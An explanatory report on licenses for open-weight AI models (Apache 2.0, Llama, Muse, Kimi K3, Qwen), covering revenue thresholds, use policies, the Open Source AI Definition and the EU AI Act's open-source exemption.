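Size only partly predicts the license. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released its main models, which are among the largest available, under the plain MIT License since R1 in January 2025. Mistral Large 3 is nearly as big as Muse Spark Open and uses Apache 2.0. NVIDIA has moved several model families to OpenMDW, another permissive license.

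### A worked example of a hosting company

The table shows what a hypothetical US company would owe for adding a model under each license. The company earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, all from hosting models that customers reach over the internet. It has no affiliates and far fewer than 700 million users.

| License | Separate license needed? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | No | None unless it distributes copies |
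| Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 | No | Display "Built with Llama", supply the license, follow the use policy |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, because $30 million exceeds $20 million over 12 months | Keep the notices in any copies |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No, on the reported threshold of $50 million over 12 months | Keep the notices in any copies |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Yes, at any revenue | Keep the notices in any copies |
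| Muse Model License | No if the $20 million is monthly, yes if it is annual | Display "Built with Muse", follow the use policy |

The answer for Muse is the least certain. Lambert gives the $20 million threshold as monthly, which would be $240 million a year, eight times what this company earns. Press accounts differ on whether the figure is monthly or annual, and if it is annual, the company would already be over the limit. It should check the license text before offering the model.

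When a company needs a separate license, neither the Kimi K3 license nor the Qwen Community License sets a price or requires the developer to agree to one. A company that had already built its service around either model would be negotiating from a weak position. With a model released under Apache 2.0, the company pays no license fees for as long as it keeps using that release.

The company might try to avoid the Kimi K3 clause by forwarding its customers' requests to another host. Forwarding is not model as a service, but the company still runs a model-as-a-service business with its other models, so the clause may still apply. Forwarding only to Moonshot-certified partners is safer because the license expressly exempts use through them.

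If the company grew to $60 million a year, it would also need a license for Qwen3.8-Max. Its obligations under Apache 2.0 and the Llama license would not change.

A hospital group with $3 billion in annual revenue, running a model only for its own staff, could use Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without asking permission. It would need a separate deal to use Devstral 2, because Mistral's clause applies based on a company's size, regardless of what it sells.

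### Why developers choose each kind

Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms. It gave autonomy, control and clarity as its reasons for moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. It said developers could modify the models as they liked, run them on their own machines, and rely on familiar terms "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

Companies can also have commercial reasons for giving away weights. Fortune (2026) credits Llama with giving Meta influence over the wider AI industry, even as rivals made more money by selling access to closed models. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Nick Patience (2026) argues that Muse Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue, because Meta earns its money from advertising and would not have sold much access to a model of that size. He thinks Meta chose Apache 2.0 to win over computer makers and software vendors, who avoid building products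 on a license with conditions. The drawbacks for Meta, in his view, are that it receives no usage data from copies that other people run and that competitors may use Muse Glimmer to train their own models.

That reasoning is weaker for a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Most customers cannot run one themselves, so they rent access from a cloud company, which would owe the developer nothing under Apache 2.0. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals with large US technology companies and has signed some with smaller cloud platforms. The $20 million threshold gives those companies a reason to negotiate. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. If so, the threshold exempts small startups but almost none of the commercially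 important hosts.

Mistral likewise presented its 2024 restrictions as a balance between openness and business growth. Meta has explained its terms less fully. It said in its announcement of Muse Spark Open that they "allow many developers to use the model for free", but gave no reason for charging the others.

eWeek sees Alibaba's two licenses as a single sales strategy. Developers start with the free 27B model, grow, and eventually need the larger one, at which point they have to pay. This is plausible for hosts and makers of coding assistants, but eWeek goes too far in suggesting that any truly successful company ends up paying. On eWeek's own account of the license, a large bank could run Qwen3.8-Max internally without a separate license. The theory is also an outside reading of Alibaba's motives, not an explanation that Alibaba has given.

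Custom terms can also fail commercially. In July 2023, Hugging Face put text-generation-inference, software that companies use to run models, under a custom license to stop larger firms from hosting copies of its paid service. The following April, it reported that the license had not brought in new business by itself and had complicated outside contributions because people were unsure of their legal position (quoted in Willison, 2024). However, program code like this depends on outside contributors more than a finished set of weights does, and a developer with one of the strongest open models has more bargaining power than Hugging Face had.

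### Whether licenses affect adoption

Lambert thinks that, for now, licenses "haven't been the determining factor of AI adoption". He writes that almost nobody complies with the display rules, and he expects many companies to ignore the Muse license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He still considers complex custom licenses an unnecessary risk for developers trying to win users, because licenses could come to matter more.

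Gemma's history supports him. Before Google switched to Apache 2.0, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants under the old terms. Large hosts also offer models with restrictive licenses. Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and several others offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and Willison counted seven providers of Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out.

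Many users care more about other things than the license. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and performance, and he expected this to help Muse Spark Open. Without that model and Beam, the first model from the US startup Reflection AI, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outperformed the best Western one, by his count. Patience attributes Meta's earlier loss of ground to the poor reception of Llama 4 and to Chinese competition, though he also thinks developers had grown skeptical of what Meta meant by "open".

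Download counts can't show how much a license deters use, because they leave out companies whose lawyers rejected a model before anyone downloaded it. They also don't separate hobbyists from hosts, which have to consider revenue thresholds that hobbyists can ignore. The 2026 license conditions apply mainly to hosts, so they may affect prices first. Most of the providers Willison found charged the same for Kimi K3 as its developer, Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One possible reason is that hosts that owe the developer a share of revenue have less room to undercut it, but the high cost of running such a large model could also explain the matching prices.

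## Whether an Apache license makes a model open source

A work is open source only if people are free to use it for any purpose and can get what they need to study and change it. An Apache license grants the freedom of use, but it doesn't require the licensor to publish training data or code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have a license the Initiative approves, but that this doesn't mean the models meet the Initiative's definition of open source AI.

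Ordinary software can also have an approved license without being open source. The Initiative's Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria, requires a program to include its source code, but Apache 2.0 lets a licensor release only the compiled form.

### Freedom of use

The fifth criterion in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Under the sixth, a license may not restrict use in any field, such as business or genetic research. The annotation explains that the main aim of the sixth criterion was to stop licenses from shutting out commercial users.

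Restrictions also tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. A University of California license once barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. After apartheid ended, people who had acquired the program under that license still had to keep the restriction in their own versions.

Apache 2.0 meets these criteria. The Llama and Muse licenses do not, because they include use policies and special terms for large companies.

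### Use policies published beside the license

Some developers want both the Apache label and a list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues counted 223 Apache models among the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face and also looked for use policies. As of January 11, 2026, 106 of the 500 (21.2%) had one, but none of those used Apache. Custom licenses included the policy for 89 of them, and the other 17 were Gemma models, which Google released under its own terms at the time.

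The count leaves out 96 Qwen models, most of them under Apache 2.0. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it. Counting those models would raise the share with a policy to about 40%.

Chae and colleagues argue that an Apache license often overrides a use policy published beside it. They rely on the broad grant in section 2, the complete list of redistribution conditions in section 4, and a rule they attribute to section 9, that users need not accept the license. That rule is not in section 9, which concerns redistributors who offer support or a warranty (SPDX's standard copy, *Apache License 2.0*). Chae and colleagues reproduce the clause correctly in their own redraft of the license. They may have been thinking of version 3 of the GPL, whose section 9 is headed "Acceptance Not Required for Having Copies" (quoted in Schleizer 2019,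 *GPL developer protections*).

The mistake does little harm to their argument, because other parts of the license support it. The license defines "License" as the terms in sections 1 through 9, so a policy on a separate web page is not a condition of the grant. Putting the policy in the NOTICE file would not make it one either, since the contents of that file "do not modify the License".

Chae and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that the license leaves no room for limits on downstream use. Section 4 allows new terms on derivatives, so a company could fine-tune an Apache model and forbid its customers to use the result for medical diagnosis. The customers could still use the original model for diagnosis.

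Three releases show that a usage policy's effect depends on what it contains and how users encounter it. OpenAI published gpt-oss with a short usage policy under which users agree to comply with applicable law. The law already binds them, so the policy contains almost nothing for the license to override.

Alibaba's policy for Qwen goes further and covers high-risk uses and the protection of minors. Chae and colleagues list warnings and removal among its sanctions. These would suit accounts on a service Alibaba runs, but Alibaba cannot remove a model from somebody else's server. Someone who downloads Qwen weights under Apache 2.0 may also never see the policy, and Alibaba would struggle to prove that they agreed to it, so the override argument is convincing here.

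Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is a harder case. The project is led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing center. The weights are under Apache 2.0, but *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a gated download that records each user's agreement to an acceptable use policy. Nothing in Apache 2.0 prevents a licensor from making a separate contract with a user, so a downloader who breaks the policy may be in breach of contract while keeping the copyright license. The downloader could reply that the Apache grant had already permitted the conduct, and it is unclear who would win. Section 4 of the license allows redistribution, and someone who gets the weights from a third party has not agreed to the policy.

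The Open Source Initiative also wrote the tenth criterion of its Open Source Definition against licenses that require a gesture of assent, such as a click, which gets in the way of mirrors and code reuse. Apertus probably avoids the problem, since the click is a condition of one download page and people who redistribute the weights don't have to impose the same condition.

### The misuse objection

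A developer cannot withdraw permission from criminals who use its Apache-licensed model for fraud, because the grant is irrevocable and fraud does not break any of the license's conditions. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is only a partial safeguard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users can fine-tune open weights to remove safety behavior and can misuse released models at scale.

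One proposed remedy is to write the restrictions into the license. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Apache text by adding forbidden uses and requiring anyone who redistributes the software to keep those restrictions. The adapted license also sets out what must happen after a breach. The large multilingual model BLOOM has a license of this kind. Such licenses fail the sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, however sensible the restrictions are.

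Defenders of permissive terms reply that restrictions would not stop determined misusers, such as a gang already willing to break fraud law. Chae and colleagues, who favor use policies, concede much of this. Violations, they note, are hard to detect once weights circulate freely, violators may be in other countries, and developers of open-weight models often have no way to monitor use. They answer that a policy can still shape what a community considers acceptable, and that hosting sites can remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. But a hosting site could remove those models under its own rules, whatever their license.

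License restrictions do very little against anonymous criminals, but they have more force against identifiable companies. A developer could find a surveillance vendor or a cloud host that openly broke its terms, and the threat of a lawsuit might be enough to stop it. Releasing a model under Apache 2.0 gives up that leverage, which is a significant loss for a developer worried about corporate misuse.

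For the most dangerous capabilities, the decision to publish matters much more than the choice of license. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should test what a model could do without its refusal training, because fine-tuning can remove that training. They think a single risk that is both likely and severe can be enough to block a release.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. People must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative also requires developers to provide three things:

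- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under approved licenses.
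- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under approved terms.

These requirements apply even if a developer claims to offer only "open source weights". Weights released alone under Apache 2.0 meet the third requirement but not the other two. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do not qualify because the company did not release their training code or a full account of their data.

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as an example of data that a developer may use but not share. The developer must describe the records in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The answers are stricter than the definition in requiring developers to share any data they legally can, whereas the definition requires a list of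 public data and where to obtain it.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. The Initiative published the results without breaking them down by model, so the two middle columns below are inferred from the models' licenses and what their developers released.

| Model | Free for any use? | Data information and code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Pythia, T5 | Yes | Yes | Passed |
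| Mixtral, Grok | Yes | No | Failed |
| BLOOM, StarCoder2 | No | Probably | Would probably pass under different terms |
| Llama 2 | No | No | Failed |

Mixtral and Grok had the same Apache license as OLMo, so the license cannot explain why OLMo passed and they did not. OLMo's developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data and code along with the weights. The Open Source Initiative stresses that the results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so nobody confirms or rejects a developer's claim that its model is open source.

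### What access to the data makes possible

Apertus is one of the few recent models whose developers publish nearly everything. Every training dataset is public, and the team identifies the version it used. The team also released the training code, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation tools. Apertus plausibly meets the access requirements of the Open Source AI Definition. Its use policy makes it less certain that Apertus meets the requirement that people be able to use the system for any purpose.

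Published training data helps people investigate a model's faults. Xu and colleagues' finished models sometimes claim that another company created them, especially in less common languages. The team searched the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that gave the models another company's identity. They suspect a subtler influence from text written by other AI systems. Outsiders can repeat the search or look for a different cause. With a weights-only model, users could fine-tune the same fault away but would have no training data to search.

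Rebuilding a model takes a lot of computation even when its training materials are available. The main training runs that turned Apertus 1.0 into version 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, and the original training used several times as much energy. Few universities could repeat that work, although many could inspect the data or continue training from a checkpoint.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla set this finding beside the Initiative's ten criteria for open source software, but those do not mention training data. The requirement comes from the Initiative's newer definition of open source AI. The review is better evidence about well-known models than about open models in general, since Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium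 for publishing its weights, data and training code.

### Too strict or too lax

Some critics think the AI definition requires too much. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organizations that manage open-source software, include the objection that people have made thousands of Llama derivatives without Meta's training code. According to the slides, none of the top commercial releases meets the definition. The Llama example shows that developers can make many useful changes with weights alone. It does not cover changes that require retraining, such as removing a set of documents from the training data, or checks on whether that data included the test questions.

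Others think the definition demands too little. One thread on the Initiative's forum is titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, would call a system trained on private medical data "nonfree", though it accepts that using one could be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and he expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

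The Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because laws that permit training on data often limit republishing it. Mozilla defended the compromise on similar grounds while calling for more open datasets. Apertus weakens this reply, since its developers trained a 70-billion-parameter model entirely on public data. But Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability, and public data helps little in fields such as medicine. The compromise seems reasonable when a developer cannot lawfully share the data, but it is harder to defend when the developer could publish the data and only lists it.

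Another approach is to grade openness. The European Open Source AI Index assesses data, weights, training code, documentation and licenses separately, and its August 2026 list includes Olmo 3 and Apertus. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, also treats openness as a matter of degree in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). A participant in the forum thread objected that grades help "open washers", companies that want the label without releasing much. Grades give a buyer more information than a single label does, but a law that exempts open-source models needs a clear cutoff.

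### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act draws such a line, and it differs from both of the Initiative's definitions. Providers of general-purpose AI models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) exempts providers from both duties for models under a free and open-source license. To qualify, as Chae and colleagues explain, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, which a model card can often supply. The exemption does not require training code or detailed information about the data, so a model can qualify in Europe and still fail the Open Source AI Definition.

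The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list license terms that disqualify a model:

- limits to noncommercial or research use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial license for particular uses

Apache 2.0 has none of these terms. Llama's user threshold matches the third, and the separate licenses required for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 appear to match the fourth. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model. However, the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore add a narrow safety clause that the Open Source Definition forbids and perhaps still keep the European exemption.

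Providers of exempt models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act's recitals explain that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the provider respected copyright. The Apertus team has published documents on both subjects.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights and a model card can replace some paperwork, but it does not reduce a dangerous capability. According to the recitals, the necessary measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

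A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model trained on about 17 trillion tokens across its two versions. By this estimate, it used 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³), or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 70% of the threshold. With 50% more training data, the same model would cross the threshold and lose the exemption, even though its license had not changed.
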